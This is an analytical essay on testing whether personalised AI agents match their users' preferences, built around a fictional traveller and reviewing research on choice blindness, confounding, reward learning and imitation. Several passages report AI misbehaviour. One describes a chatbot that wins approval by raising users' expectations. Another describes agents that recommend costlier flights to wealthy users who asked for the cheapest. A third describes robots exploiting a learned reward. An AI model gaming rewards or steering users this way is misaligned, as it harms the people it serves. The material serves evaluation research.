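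In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) tested whether people notice more swaps than they report. They ran a computer version with 64 people, using colour photographs in one experiment and faces in another. Afterwards they revealed the trick and asked participants which pairs had been swapped. Participants correctly identified about two thirds (135 of 206) of the swaps they had not clearly reported at the time. Their pupils had also widened at unreported swaps, as pupils do when people are surprised. Many participants said they had kept quiet because they thought they had pressed the wrong key or that the swaps were part of the experiment.

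The two-thirds figure combines very different results. Participants identified 83% of the unreported swaps of colour photographs but only 29% of the unreported swaps of faces. Some correct answers must have been lucky guesses. But people in the faces experiment later picked out only about half of the swaps they had reported at the time, so the memory test missed some swaps they had noticed. The original finding may therefore partly hold for unfamiliar faces, which are hard to remember, but it is a poor guide to choices in general.

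A "yes" from Ines is unreliable whether she missed the difference between her choice and the agent's or noticed it and kept quiet, but the remedy depends on which happened. If she is keeping quiet, it may be enough to tell her that some of the flights are wrong and that she should object. If she has forgotten what she wanted, the tester needs a record of her choice from before she saw the agent's.

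There are also reasons to expect Ines to do better than these participants. None of the experiments asked people directly whether the item they were shown was their choice, and people are more likely to check when asked directly. Most of the choices had no consequences for the participants, whereas Ines has to catch the flight. Grassi and colleagues found that people reported more swaps when they were confident in their choices, and they cite an experiment in which children detected about 85% of swaps between familiar brands of chocolate. Ines is therefore most likely to accept a wrong flight when she hardly cares which one she gets, so the error matters least.

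The tester can measure how readily she accepts wrong flights by planting some that she has already turned down. Ines should agree to this beforehand, and the tester shouldn't actually book them. If she approves a share s of the flights that match her choice and a share f of those that don't, then

approval rate = agreement rate × s + (1 − agreement rate) × f

Suppose s is 95% and f is 60%. An agent that agrees with her 84% of the time will get 89% approval, and one that agrees with her 70% of the time will get about 85%. A 14-point difference in agreement becomes a 5-point difference in approval, which a tester could easily miss. The tester can also invert the formula to estimate agreement from approval, but this nearly triples any error in the approval rate. Planted flights need to be as tempting as the agent's real mistakes, or the estimate of f will be too low.

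### Advisers that share a decision or its reasons

Acceptance also depends on what a person wants the agent for. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, studied this with 121 people in the US and the UK. A questionnaire measured each person's values, and the participant then read advice from three AI advisers on eight everyday dilemmas. For example, someone who valued caring for friends more than achievement might read about a choice between a close friend's birthday party and preparing for a work presentation:

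| Adviser | Recommendation | Reason | Chosen when asking for advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares decision and reasons | Go to the party | It shows you care | 31% |
| Shares decision only | Go to the party | It strengthens your reputation | 29% |
| Shares reasons only | Stay at home | Friendships last if you don't overextend yourself | 40% |

People most often wanted advice from the adviser that shared their reasons but recommended the other option. The researchers suggest that people may value an alternative grounded in what they care about. If so, a user's approval of an adviser could be poor evidence that it would make the same decisions as the user.

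However, the researchers never asked participants what they would do in the dilemmas. They inferred the favoured decision from the questionnaire, but people who value friendship highly may still stay at home before an important presentation. Some participants who chose the third adviser may simply have agreed with its recommendation.

When participants chose advisers for new tasks, such as replying to an apology or screening job candidates, they no longer clearly preferred that adviser or any other. The result on autonomy was clearer. Participants refused to use any of the advisers in 12% of cases when they would only consult it, and in 38% when it would act for them. Both figures come from the same six tasks, so differences between tasks can't explain the gap. Participants refused in 27% of cases when the adviser would draft messages they could edit, but those messages concerned other situations.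 If Ines likes discussing flights with her agent, that is little evidence that she would let it buy them.

### When approval is the goal

A defender of acceptance measures could reply that if an agent is meant to make choices its principal would endorse, the right standard is her approval, not agreement with her earlier choice. A flight she hadn't considered but is glad to take would then be a success. This fits Fell's standard for a model that acts for a person, which is that the person feels well served.

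Fell's interviews contain cases that fit the reply. Several participants called their agent's answer better than their own. One had opposed automatic control of household appliances, but after reading his agent's answer he realised that he objected only to control by outside companies and was happy to use smart controls himself. It would be odd to count the agent's answer as an error just because it differed from his first answer.

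Endorsement can be a better goal than prediction. But immediate approval is only a rough measure of endorsement, since people may approve an agent's suggestion just because it is the one they were shown.

A tester can check for this by tossing a coin to choose which of two good flights to present as the agent's recommendation. If Ines approves 90% of the recommended flights whichever way the coin falls, her approval doesn't show which flight she prefers. She may like both equally, in which case approving either one does no harm. But if she consistently prefers one when she sees them side by side, she has been approving flights she likes less.

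Training an agent to win immediate approval is also risky. *RLHS* (2025) argues that a shopping chatbot trained on users' satisfaction during the conversation can earn good feedback by raising their expectations, even if the product later disappoints them. It proposes simulating what happens after the purchase and collecting feedback only once the evaluator has seen the outcome. For a flight, that would mean showing Ines how often travellers miss a short connection before asking her about it.

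### A better acceptance test

A more informative test for Ines would combine several of these precautions:

1. Ines chooses a flight for each of 40 new bookings, and the tester stores her choices before she sees any agent's picks.
2. A few weeks later, she rates flights picked by her own agent and by one calibrated to her colleague Marek, without knowing which is which.
3. The tester shows her a sample of her agent's picks next to her original choices, including its failures.
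4. She says which kinds of booking she would let the agent make without asking her.
5. The tester asks her again a month later, and after some real trips.

Recording her choices first makes it possible to tell agreement from persuasion, as it did in the resuscitation study. If she picked the morning flight in step 1 but approves the agent's evening flight in step 2, then without the record the agent would appear to have predicted her choice correctly.

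Marek's agent provides the comparison that the CogniPair ratings lacked. *Personalized AI Scaffolds Synergistic Multi-Turn Collaboration in Creative Work* (2025) reports a similar comparison, in which one group used an AI personalised to a randomly assigned profile. As in the identity-swap control, Marek should be someone who books similar trips. The tester should again leave out the agents' explanations, because a phrase like "since you travel for work" can make an ordinary recommendation seem personal.

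Suppose Ines approves 18 of 20 flights from her own agent and 16 of 20 from Marek's. Most of her agent's 90% approval rate doesn't depend on calibration to her, since an agent calibrated to Marek gets 80%. The difference of two flights could easily be chance, and detecting a true difference between 90% and 80% would take about 200 bookings from each agent. As in the comparison with the population baseline, the tester can save Ines time by showing her only bookings on which the two agents disagree.

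The sample should include failures about as often as they really occur. If the agent disagrees with Ines on 16% of bookings, a sample of 25 should include four disagreements, left uncorrected during the session. Showing her only mistakes would make her too wary, while Fell's participants mostly saw mistakes that the program later corrected. Fell suggests limiting agents to the kinds of action where they have shown good agreement, or letting users set those limits. After seeing the sample, Ines might let her agent book flexible tickets on its own but still approve non-refundable ones herself.

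The tester should ask Ines about the flight again before she leaves and once more after she returns, and keep the two answers separate. If she approved the evening flight at first but prefers her original choice a month later, the recommendation probably influenced her first approval. If she still prefers the evening flight, that is better evidence that she endorses it. Her answer after the trip can reflect things she couldn't have known beforehand, such as how tired she would be the next morning, but it can also reflect luck, since a storm can delay a flight that was a sensible choice.

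## Why agreement on elicited scenarios may not carry over to new situations

Ines's agent agreed with her on 84% of her held-out bookings, all of which were solo work trips within Europe. This year she will also fly to Canada with her children, travel to a funeral at two days' notice and make several trips on which the only nonstop flight leaves in the evening. The 84% may not apply to any of these, for the following reasons:

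1. A held-out score estimates agreement on situations drawn in the same way as the test scenarios.
2. Once it is in use, the agent also meets situations of other kinds.
3. Agreement on one kind of situation puts no limit on agreement on another kind, unless something links the two.
4. The score is therefore evidence about the new situations only if the tester also assumes that whatever produced agreement in the test will produce it there too.

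Step 3 holds because two agents can make identical choices on every test booking and opposite choices on every family holiday. The test score therefore can't rule out a fall in agreement, though this doesn't mean agreement will fall. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that existing tests of digital twins mainly show how well the twins predict held-out answers, and don't show how much future surveying of real people the twins could replace.

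Suppose that 70% of Ines's real bookings resemble the test, and that the agent agrees with her on 84% of those but on only 55% of the rest. Then

overall agreement = 0.7 × 0.84 + 0.3 × 0.55 ≈ 0.75

A tester who knew only the 84% could not have worked this out, because agreement on the unfamiliar bookings could be anywhere from 0 to 100%, and overall agreement anywhere from 59% to 89%.

The average also doesn't show where the most expensive errors occur. In a year with 50 bookings, the agent would make about 6 errors on the 35 familiar ones and about 7 on the 15 unfamiliar ones. If an error costs €20 on a familiar booking, such as a short work trip, and €150 on an unfamiliar one, such as a long-haul family trip, the unfamiliar bookings account for about 90% of the total cost of errors.

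The 84% agreement can carry over only if the agent learned the preferences behind Ines's answers, not something that happened to coincide with them. Ines must also have the same preferences in the new situations, including when her choices have real consequences. And the agent must act on those preferences when it has to find and book the flights itself. Researchers have found cases where each of these conditions fails.

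### Confounded features

In Ines's simulator, the nonstop flight always left in the morning, so a dislike of connections and a liking for mornings explain her 42 nonstop choices equally well. Features that always occur together like this are confounded: you can't tell from the data which one the principal cares about.

The held-out test can't separate these explanations, because its 100 bookings came from the same simulator. An agent that had learned to pick morning flights could score 84% as easily as one that had learned to avoid connections. They would choose differently only on a trip where the nonstop flight leaves at 7 p.m., and Ines has never answered one of those. Another thousand bookings from the simulator wouldn't help. (Reward functions inferred from real behaviour can be ambiguous in the same way.)

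*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested what language models do with confounded examples. In one illustration, a patient always chooses doctors who take time to explain the treatment options, and by coincidence these doctors all specialise in family medicine. An assistant that had learned to match the specialty instead of the willingness to explain would recommend family doctors who explain nothing and pass over doctors in other specialties who explain well.

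The benchmark creates such coincidences on purpose and then removes them:

1. The researchers pick two values, such as avoiding harm and justice, and two surface features, such as formal and informal language.
2. A model reads 5, 20 or 40 examples of one user's choices between AI tools. The user always prefers the tool that avoids harm and uses formal language to the one that promotes justice and uses informal language.
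3. The researchers swap the surface features. The user now has a choice between a tool that avoids harm in informal language and one that promotes justice in formal language.
4. The model predicts which tool the user would choose. The score is the share of predictions that follow the value instead of the surface feature.

The benchmark has 400 such combinations, set in areas like healthcare, finance and education, with ten test questions for each. A model that guessed would score 0.5. All nine models tested scored below that, with a mean of 0.30, so they followed the surface feature about 70% of the time. Models scored about the same with 40 examples as with 5. The mean fell to 0.25 when the models reasoned step by step, and rose only to 0.33 when the researchers told them explicitly to follow the user's underlying value.

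The examples fit both explanations, and a user who always picks formal language may simply like formal language, so the score of 0.30 doesn't mean that the models were wrong 70% of the time. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that values don't always guide choices, and they describe perfect confounding as a worst case. They checked with human participants that the options expressed the intended values, but they told those participants which values were involved. Nobody measured how often people would follow the value if they had only the confounded examples, so there is no human score to compare with the 0.30. The result does show that when two explanations fitted equally well, these models usually acted on the more superficial one.

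The models were versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3, all now old. Nobody appears to have published results for newer ones. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones overall, which suggests size alone won't change the default. But current models differ from these in much more than size, so 0.30 is a poor estimate for an agent built today.

Developers can weaken a confound by adding cases in which the confounded features do not occur together. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) trained a small language model to recommend one of two hotels. The better hotel depended mainly on price, distance and star rating. Seven irrelevant details, such as the age of the building, were correlated with quality in the training data, and the correlation was reversed in the test. The researchers addressed this by adding ties, in which a good hotel appears with different irrelevant details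 and counts as equally good. With 500 carefully selected ties, the model picked the better hotel 92.1% of the time after the reversal, compared with 74.6% for another way of using ties. However, the researchers knew which details were irrelevant because they had written the rule for quality. Ines's developer would have to suspect that departure time was a problem before adding bookings to correct it.

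A language model's stereotypes can create a confound even when the scenarios contain none. If the model associates business travellers with aisle seats, and Ines does prefer them, a high score on her seat choices doesn't show whether the agent learned this from her. According to *APM* (2026), a model can look personalised in this way without having observed the user at all. An agent relying on the stereotype may choose the right seat for Ines's work trips but still book an aisle seat on holiday, when she sits in the middle between her children.

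### Changed circumstances and new topics

An agent can identify the features that matter to Ines and still fail because she weighs them differently on another trip. She might accept a four-hour wait in Frankfurt to save €100 when traveling alone, but pay €300 to avoid the same wait when traveling with two tired children.

Li, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *HugAgent*, measured how well language models predict a person's views when conditions or topics change. Their data came from 54 people, who filled in questionnaires and talked to a chatbot about healthcare, surveillance cameras and zoning, which is the regulation of what people may build where. The models then used a person's answers to predict two things:

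- current views, such as whether more reliable technology would make the person more or less favourable to cameras
- views under new conditions, such as how far the person would support cameras if operators kept the footage for only two days and checked it only after a problem

The second kind of prediction counted as correct if it came within one point on a five-point scale or two points on a ten-point scale. Because of this tolerance, the two accuracy figures aren't directly comparable, but each can be compared with people's own consistency on the same questions.

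Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 76.0% of people's current views right. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 65.8%, and people who answered again two weeks later matched their earlier answers 84.8% of the time, so the model closed about 54% of the gap between those two figures. For views under new conditions, the model scored 68.6%, the most common answer 58.2%, and people's consistency was 85.7%, so the model closed only about 38% of the gap. The consistency figures are rough because they come from just 13 people.

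Many of the errors on new conditions came from the models' tendency to predict that a person's view would stay the same. On healthcare, GPT-4o was right only 49% of the time about whether a view would change, but 89% of the time when asked about the direction of change. Accuracy on new conditions stayed within one point however much of the interview a model read. An agent with the same tendency would keep booking Ines's usual connection through Frankfurt during a strike there, even if it had been told about the strike.

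Changing the topic did more damage. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4o a person's interview on one topic and had it predict the same person's views on another:

| Basis of the prediction | Current views | Views under new conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Person's answers on the same topic | 74.7% | 63.1% |
| Person's answers on another topic | 58.6% | 44.6% |
| Demographic facts only | 58.5% | 39.8% |
| Most common answer (no model) | 65.8% | 58.2% |
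| Person's own answers two weeks later | 84.8% | 85.7% |

Interviewing a person on one topic barely improved the model's predictions of their current views on another topic, and improved its predictions of their views under new conditions by about five points. In both cases, guessing the most common answer would have been more accurate. A tester who checked the model only on the interview topic would not have found this.

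GPT-4o is an old model, and the participants were reporting opinions on public policy, which may be less consistent than one person's tastes in travel. Attitudes to risk seem to carry over in part. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite a survey in which people's willingness to take risks in one area of life, such as driving, health or money, correlated at about 0.5 with their willingness in another, so attitudes in one area account for about a quarter of the variation in another. If Ines takes chances with connections, that is only weak evidence of how she would invest her savings.

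Calibration can also miss a preference because the subject never came up. In *AI and My Values* (2026), a language model inferred people's values from casual conversations, and the researchers compared its ratings with a questionnaire the same people had filled in. On a six-point scale, the ratings matched exactly 30% of the time and came within one point 64% of the time, compared with 17% and 44% for two sets of random ratings. The model was at a disadvantage on values the conversation hadn't touched. Similarly, 60 solo trips can't show how much Ines would pay to sit next to her children.

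An agent can also make the opposite mistake and apply a preference where it doesn't belong. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) describes an assistant with a stored note that its user enjoys a lively home and small reunions. The user asks what to buy for a moody cat. Words such as "lively" and "reunion" had almost no chance of appearing in the answer without the note, but became much more likely with it.

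Even within one kind of task, a person's preferences can depend on the subject. *EXACT* (2026) describes a user whose preferences among written summaries fell into two groups by topic. A method that looked up the preferences relevant to each new request did better than one that applied a single set to every request. But looking up preferences only works if the agent has relevant ones, and Ines's agent has none for a family trip to Canada.

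### Hypothetical answers and real consequences

Ines's simulated bookings had no real consequences for her. If she picked a 45-minute connection, she never had to run for a gate. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky defended using hypothetical questions by assuming that people often know how they would behave if the choice were real. In *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (2002), Holt and Laury tested this assumption with lotteries.

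Participants chose between a safe lottery and a risky one ten times. The safe lottery paid $2.00 or $1.60, and the risky one paid $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize was the same for both lotteries and rose from 10% in the first pair to 100% in the tenth. In the fifth pair, both higher prizes had a 50% chance, so the safe lottery was worth $1.80 on average and the risky one about $1.98. Someone who cared only about average winnings would choose the safe lottery four times and then switch. Someone who disliked risk would switch later, so the number of safe choices measures caution.

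People averaged 5.2 safe choices with these small sums. Holt and Laury then multiplied the prizes by 20, 50 or 90. At 90 times the original prizes, the safe lottery paid $180 or $144 and the risky one $346.50 or $9. People averaged 5.3 safe choices when these prizes were hypothetical and 7.2 when they were real.

Harrison, Johnson and colleagues (2005), in a comment also called *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, objected that participants had always made the choices for large real prizes after other lottery choices. Practice might therefore have changed their answers. In their own data, people made 6.4 safe choices for prizes 10 times higher if they had first chosen for small prizes, but 6.0 if they had not. Holt and Laury replied with a new experiment in which each person made only one set of ten choices:

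| Average number of safe choices | Small prizes | Prizes 20 times higher |
|---|---|---|
| Real money | 5.7 | 6.7 |
| Hypothetical | 5.6 | 5.7 |

The difference survived. Raising the prizes made people more cautious only when the money was real.

Suppose each person chooses between a safe and a risky lottery in ten pairs, and would switch to the risky one exactly one pair later for large real prizes than for hypothetical ones. An agent that reproduced all their hypothetical answers would score 100% on a held-out test of hypothetical choices but get one real decision in ten wrong. Someone who switches at the seventh pair when the prizes are hypothetical would, with real money, choose the safe lottery on that pair and give up about $17 in average winnings.

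Real and hypothetical choices differed when the prizes were large, but hardly at all when they were small. Ines's simulated answers may therefore be a good guide to which €80 flight she would take to Milan, but a worse guide to how she would risk €3,000 worth of family tickets. If she is like Holt and Laury's participants, the agent will book tighter connections than she would on the trips where missing one costs the most.

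Other researchers have found no such gap. Barreda et al. (2011) cite an experiment by Kühberger and colleagues in which people made the same choices for large hypothetical payoffs as for large real ones, and a study by Faff and colleagues that also found no significant difference. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects*, argues that recent findings of this kind don't justify giving up real stakes. Even if the average answer is the same with real and hypothetical stakes, the effect of changing something else in the experiment may differ. Matching averages are even less reassuring for a personal agent, because if half of a group became more cautious with real money and half became bolder by the same amount, the average would stay the same even though hypothetical answers would mislead every person's agent.

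How cautious a person seems can also depend on how the tester asks. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite a review by Holt and Laury which found that different methods of measuring attitudes to risk don't even rank people in the same order from least to most cautious. Ines may seem more cautious than Marek when both choose between pairs of flights in the simulator, but less cautious when both state the most they would pay for a longer connection. A held-out test that uses the same method as calibration can't reveal this, because both sets of answers share any bias in the method.

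### Judging an action and carrying it out

A held-out test usually gives the agent a description of a situation and a few options. An agent in use has to search for the options, decide which details matter and call the tools that carry out its choice. It also has to decide whether to go ahead or check with the user first, and users differ on which they prefer.

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) compared the decisions ten models made about described actions with what they did when they had tools. The benchmark contains 156 short scenarios. In one, a user says, "Clean up generated files in my Downloads folder", and the proposed action is to move an image to the trash. A matching scenario is the same except that the action deletes the image permanently. The model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse.

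For 48 of the scenarios, Pochampally also gave the models the same instruction as a task to carry out, with 15 simulated tools and no proposed action. The models could always ask the user. Every model asked less often than it had when judging the described action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked for permission in 47.5% of its judgements but asked the user a question in only 4.2% of the tasks. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, the figures were 40.0% and 6.7%.

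In the tasks, the models had to come up with an action themselves, their answers had a different format, and nothing mentioned permission. Because these things all changed at once, Pochampally can't say which of them caused the drop. Each model's judgements did partly predict its actions, as it used the expected tool more often in the scenarios where it was more willing to act (correlations of 0.41 to 0.75). But comparisons between models did not carry over, so a developer who picked the model that seemed most careful in its judgements would not necessarily get the one that was most careful in use.

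An agent can have a high agreement rate without attending to the features that should matter. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agreed with the majority of three human annotators in 73.4% of scenarios, the highest rate of any model, but it was no less willing to act in any of the 12 pairs in which only the stakes were meant to rise. Pochampally also wrote a crude rule that asks for permission whenever certain risky words appear. The rule agreed with the annotators 69.1% of the time, more often than eight of the ten models did, but it changed its decision in only 9 of the 48 matched pairs. The comparison with the models favours the rule, because Pochampally wrote it after looking at the scenarios.

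The annotators were three computer science students, not the agents' principals, and they often disagreed with one another. So the benchmark doesn't show how well any model would match Ines's own wishes about when to ask. But the drop in asking doesn't depend on the annotators, because it comes from comparing each model with itself.

An agent in use may also have information it lacked in the test. Ines's agent took its held-out test with the same facts she had about each booking, but once in use, it can also read her email. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) tested how access to personal information changes an agent's recommendations. In one run, a user wanted the most affordable flight to Chicago. Without information about the user, the agent recommended a $91 economy ticket. With access to the user's data, it found three emails about finance and recommended a $601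 business-class ticket, although the $91 ticket was still available.

That was a single run, but the researchers found the same pattern across 325,000 trials with 13 models. They invented 32 users, all called Alex, who differed in wealth, job, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. Each Alex made the same requests, and the agent recommended five options from a fixed list of 200. Eight of the models consistently recommended more expensive options to wealthier users. When the models could look up a user's profile, the average difference for flights was $198 with Claude Opus 4.8 and $92 with GPT-5.5. The difference nearly disappeared when the researchers blocked access to financial information.

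A more expensive recommendation can still match a user's preferences. If Alex says only "I have a meeting in Chicago", a wealthy Alex might well prefer a more comfortable seat, though nobody can check this because Alex is fictional. Recommending a more expensive flight is harder to defend when Alex asks for the cheapest one. In that case, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poorer ones. The gap was much smaller for GPT-5 ($21) and Claude Opus 4.8 ($20), so the problem isn't this severe in all models. The agents rarely mentioned that they had weighed price against anything else.

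In both studies, models did much better with precise instructions. A price limit in dollars brought the gap between rich and poor users close to zero for most capable models. When Pochampally tested three models on written rules about when to ask, they followed the rules with 97% to 100% accuracy. An agent's behaviour in use is therefore hardest to predict from a test when the principal leaves decisions to its judgement, and calibrated agents are meant to make such decisions.

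### Assessments that do carry over

Some assessments predict behaviour well beyond the questions they are based on. McVay and colleagues found that medics' answers to short text scenarios predicted how they treated casualties in virtual reality. Barreda et al. cite a study by Dohmen and colleagues in which a single general question about willingness to take risks predicted people's lottery choices quite well. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes Centaur, a language model trained on the results of psychology experiments, which predicted people's behaviour better even in new tasks and subject areas. But it reports later evidence that telling an ordinary chat model to adopt someone's persona didn't improve predictions about individuals.

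Results from one area can help in another if both depend on the same underlying trait. *PACIFIC* (2026) tested whether a model could use someone's preferences in some areas of life to answer questions about another. Accuracy was 46.25% without preferences and 82.5% with preferences that reflected the same personality trait as the question. Adding unrelated preferences weakened the benefit. This may help explain why the medics' scores carried over to virtual reality while the interviews in HugAgent did not carry over to new topics. The virtual casualties tested the same attitudes as the text scenarios, whereas someone's reasons for opposing surveillance cameras may have little to do with their views on zoning. Ines's dislike of missed connections probably carries over from work trips to holidays, but her indifference to where she sits may not.

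An agent's defender could also object that disagreement in a new situation isn't always the agent's error. Ines has never taken her children on a long-haul flight, so she may have no settled preference between a night flight and a day flight with a stop, and could answer differently next week. Suppose she would repeat only 60% of her choices on unfamiliar trips. By the same calculation as for her test bookings, the best possible agent would then score only 60% to 72% on them. An agent that scored 55% would be 45 points short of perfect agreement, but only 5 to 17 points short of the best possible score.

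This objection is reasonable in Ines's case, but it doesn't explain the results in HugAgent. The people who answered twice were about as consistent on new conditions as on their current views, so they don't seem to have been more undecided about the new conditions. Indecision also doesn't explain the one-sided disagreements about car charging in Fell's study.

The tester can find out which explanation fits Ines's unfamiliar trips by asking her about some of them twice, as with the 16 disagreements in the held-out test. If her two answers about a trip differ, the agent would do better to ask her before booking.

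## Why agreement with demonstrations may not carry over

Ines's developer could avoid relying on answers to hypothetical questions by calibrating her agent on flights she has booked. Developers usually check such an agent by testing whether it reproduces choices that weren't used to calibrate it. Suppose Ines has booked flights for 40 trips. An inverse reinforcement learning program infers a reward function from 30 of them, chosen at random. For each of the other 10, the agent picks the flight that the reward function scores highest, and the developer counts how often Ines booked the same one.

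Ten trips are a small sample, but a score of 10 out of 10 is some evidence that the agent will book as Ines would on similar trips. It is much weaker evidence that the agent has learned what she cares about, because many different reward functions can lead to the same ten bookings.

### Reward functions that fit the same behaviour

Suppose the flight Ines booked was both the cheapest and the quickest on all 40 trips. To keep things simple, the program considers only price and time:

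reward = −a × price − b × hours of travel

She now has to fly somewhere new. One flight costs €200 less than the other but takes nine hours longer. The agent books the cheaper flight if 200 × a is more than 9 × b, which means that it values an hour at less than about €22. Ines's history is compatible with any value:

| What the agent minimises | Past trips matched | Choice on the new route |
|---|---|---|
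| Price only | 40 of 40 | Cheaper flight |
| Time only | 40 of 40 | Quicker flight |
| Price plus €10 per hour | 40 of 40 | Cheaper flight |
| Price plus €40 per hour | 40 of 40 | Quicker flight |

All four agents would score 10 out of 10 on the held-out trips.

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, give a formal definition of this ambiguity, following Ng and Russell. A policy, written π, is a rule that gives an action for every situation. The consistent reward set of a policy contains every reward function R under which that policy is optimal:

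CRS(π) = {R : π is optimal under R}

If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the set contains all the weights w for which

w · (Φ(s, a) − Φ(s, b)) ≥ 0

in every situation s, where a is an action the policy takes there and b is any alternative. Φ(s, a) is the expected total of each feature if the agent takes action a and then follows the policy, with later steps counting for less. For a single booking, Φ is just the flight's price and duration, so every flight that Ines turned down adds one inequality. If the rejected flight cost €60 more and took three hours longer, the inequality is 60a + 3b ≥ 0. Any positive weights satisfy it, so the booking tells the developer almost nothing. If she had once paid €80 more to save two hours, the inequality would be 2b − 80a ≥ 0. That would put the value of an hour at €40 or more and settle the choice on the new route.

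The set always includes the reward function whose weights are all zero. It scores every flight the same, so whatever Ines booked counts as optimal, but an agent that maximised it could book anything. Other reward functions in the set have a milder form of this defect. An agent that minimises only price has no reason to prefer either of two flights with the same fare, even if one takes six hours longer. Brown and colleagues therefore define a stricter "aligned" set that excludes such cases, and base their alignment tests on it.

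Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Doubling both weights gives a different reward function but never changes a choice. The developer only needs to worry about reward functions that produce the same choices on the past trips but different choices on trips Ines may take later.

A program has to choose one reward function from the set. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* suggests the one that most sharply separates the observed policy from the alternatives. This excludes the zero reward, but the result can depend on arbitrary details, such as the unit of time. Suppose the program keeps each weight between 0 and 1 and chooses the weights that give Ines's flights the largest total lead over the ones she rejected. Because her flights were both cheaper and quicker, it sets both weights to 1. If it measures time in hours, it values an hour at €1 and picks the cheaper flight on the new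 route. If it measures time in minutes, it values an hour at €60 and picks the quicker one.

An agent built on a language model has more information to use, because its training text contains a great deal about how people travel. It would probably book the quicker flight, and Ines might well approve. But the population baseline would probably have booked the same flight, so calibration would not explain the agent's success on this route.

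More varied demonstrations would help more than a larger number of similar ones. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that even perfect information about optimal behaviour doesn't identify the reward function. They show that demonstrations from sufficiently different environments can resolve the ambiguity, at least in a class of models where the person usually, but not always, takes the best option. For Ines, a different environment could be a set of routes where the cheap flights are slow.

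Variety doesn't help if the program has the wrong model of how Ines's behaviour relates to her preferences. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that every inference of this kind needs such a model, and that the true relationship is very complex. Suppose Ines's employer refuses to pay more than €400 for a flight. A program that assumes she was free to choose will infer that she strongly dislikes expensive flights. It will reproduce her work trips very well, but it will book a miserable overnight journey for her honeymoon to avoid a more expensive flight.

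### Errors that accumulate

An agent can also copy Ines's behaviour without a reward function, by learning which action she takes in which situation. If the task is to pick one flight from a list, testing the agent on held-out trips measures how well this works on similar trips. But many tasks take a series of steps, and each step changes the situation the agent faces next. If an agent that arranges whole trips books a flight to the wrong airport, it then has to find a train and a hotel in a place where Ines never had to find either.

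Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that small errors can compound in this way. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result as

J(agent) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

Here J is the expected total cost over T steps, and ε is the agent's average rate of error per step. The result rests on these assumptions:

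- Each step costs between 0 and 1.
- An error means taking a different action from the expert's.
- ε is the error rate in the situations that the expert meets, which may differ from the ones that the agent gets itself into.

Until its first error, the agent is in situations the expert would also have met, so its chance of making an error is at most ε on each of the T steps, or Tε overall. After that error, it may be in situations that no demonstration covers. In the worst case, it then incurs the maximum loss of 1 on every remaining step, for a total of at most T. Multiplying Tε by T gives T²ε.

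Suppose arranging a trip takes 20 steps and the agent errs on 1% of the steps in Ines's recorded trips. If errors had no effect on later steps, it would make 0.2 errors per trip on average. The bound allows an average of up to 20² × 0.01 = 4 errors, or 20 times as many. A 40-step trip would raise the bound to 16. Real tasks can fall anywhere below the bound. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which each output depends on the one before, and its formula gives about 1.9 errors over 20 steps.

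A held-out test on recorded trips would measure the 1% error rate per step, so a developer could report that the agent copies 99% of Ines's steps correctly even though its trips often go wrong.

The extra cost doesn't always grow quadratically. Ross and colleagues show that it is at most uTε, where ε is the error rate in the situations the agent itself reaches and u is the most that a single error can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. u is small if the agent's errors are like reserving the wrong seat, which Ines could correct in a minute without affecting the rest of the trip. It is large if the agent might buy a non-refundable ticket to the wrong city, since that can spoil every later step.

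To lower the error rate in those situations, Ross and colleagues propose DAgger. The agent acts, the expert then says what she would have done in each situation it reached, and the program adds her answers to the data and retrains the agent. This worked better than earlier methods in a racing game and in *Super Mario Bros.* Ines would have to explain how she would have fixed trips that the agent had handled badly. Unless those trips were real, her answers would again be hypothetical.

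An agent with a reward function depends less on having seen a situation before. If it lands at the wrong airport, it can still compare ways to get from there to the meeting. But the comparison is reliable only if the reward function is accurate in situations it wasn't learned from.

### When an agent optimises a learned reward

Maximising a learned reward function can lead an agent into unfamiliar situations. The agent searches for the action with the highest predicted reward, and this search tends to find actions whose reward the function overestimates.

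In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this with three simulated robot tasks. Their programs learned a reward function from 52,326 comparisons between pairs of recorded robot movements. This is closer to the choices in Ines's simulator than to a booking history, but developers test both kinds of learned reward in the same way. The researchers computed the answers to the comparisons from a known "true" reward, so they could check what the robot achieved when it maximised the learned one:

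| Task | Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the robots trained on the learned reward scored higher on it than the robots trained on the true reward did. In the feeding task, most recorded movements approached the mouth from the front, so moving the spoon further in that direction nearly always brought it closer. The program learned to reward movement in that direction, and the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. In the reaching task, fast movement was slightly correlated with success in the recordings, and the robot folded its arm and spun.

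Higher test accuracy didn't reliably lead to better behaviour. When Tien and colleagues added noise to the answers, some reward functions that were 99.5% accurate on comparisons kept out of training led to worse results than others that were 98.5% accurate.

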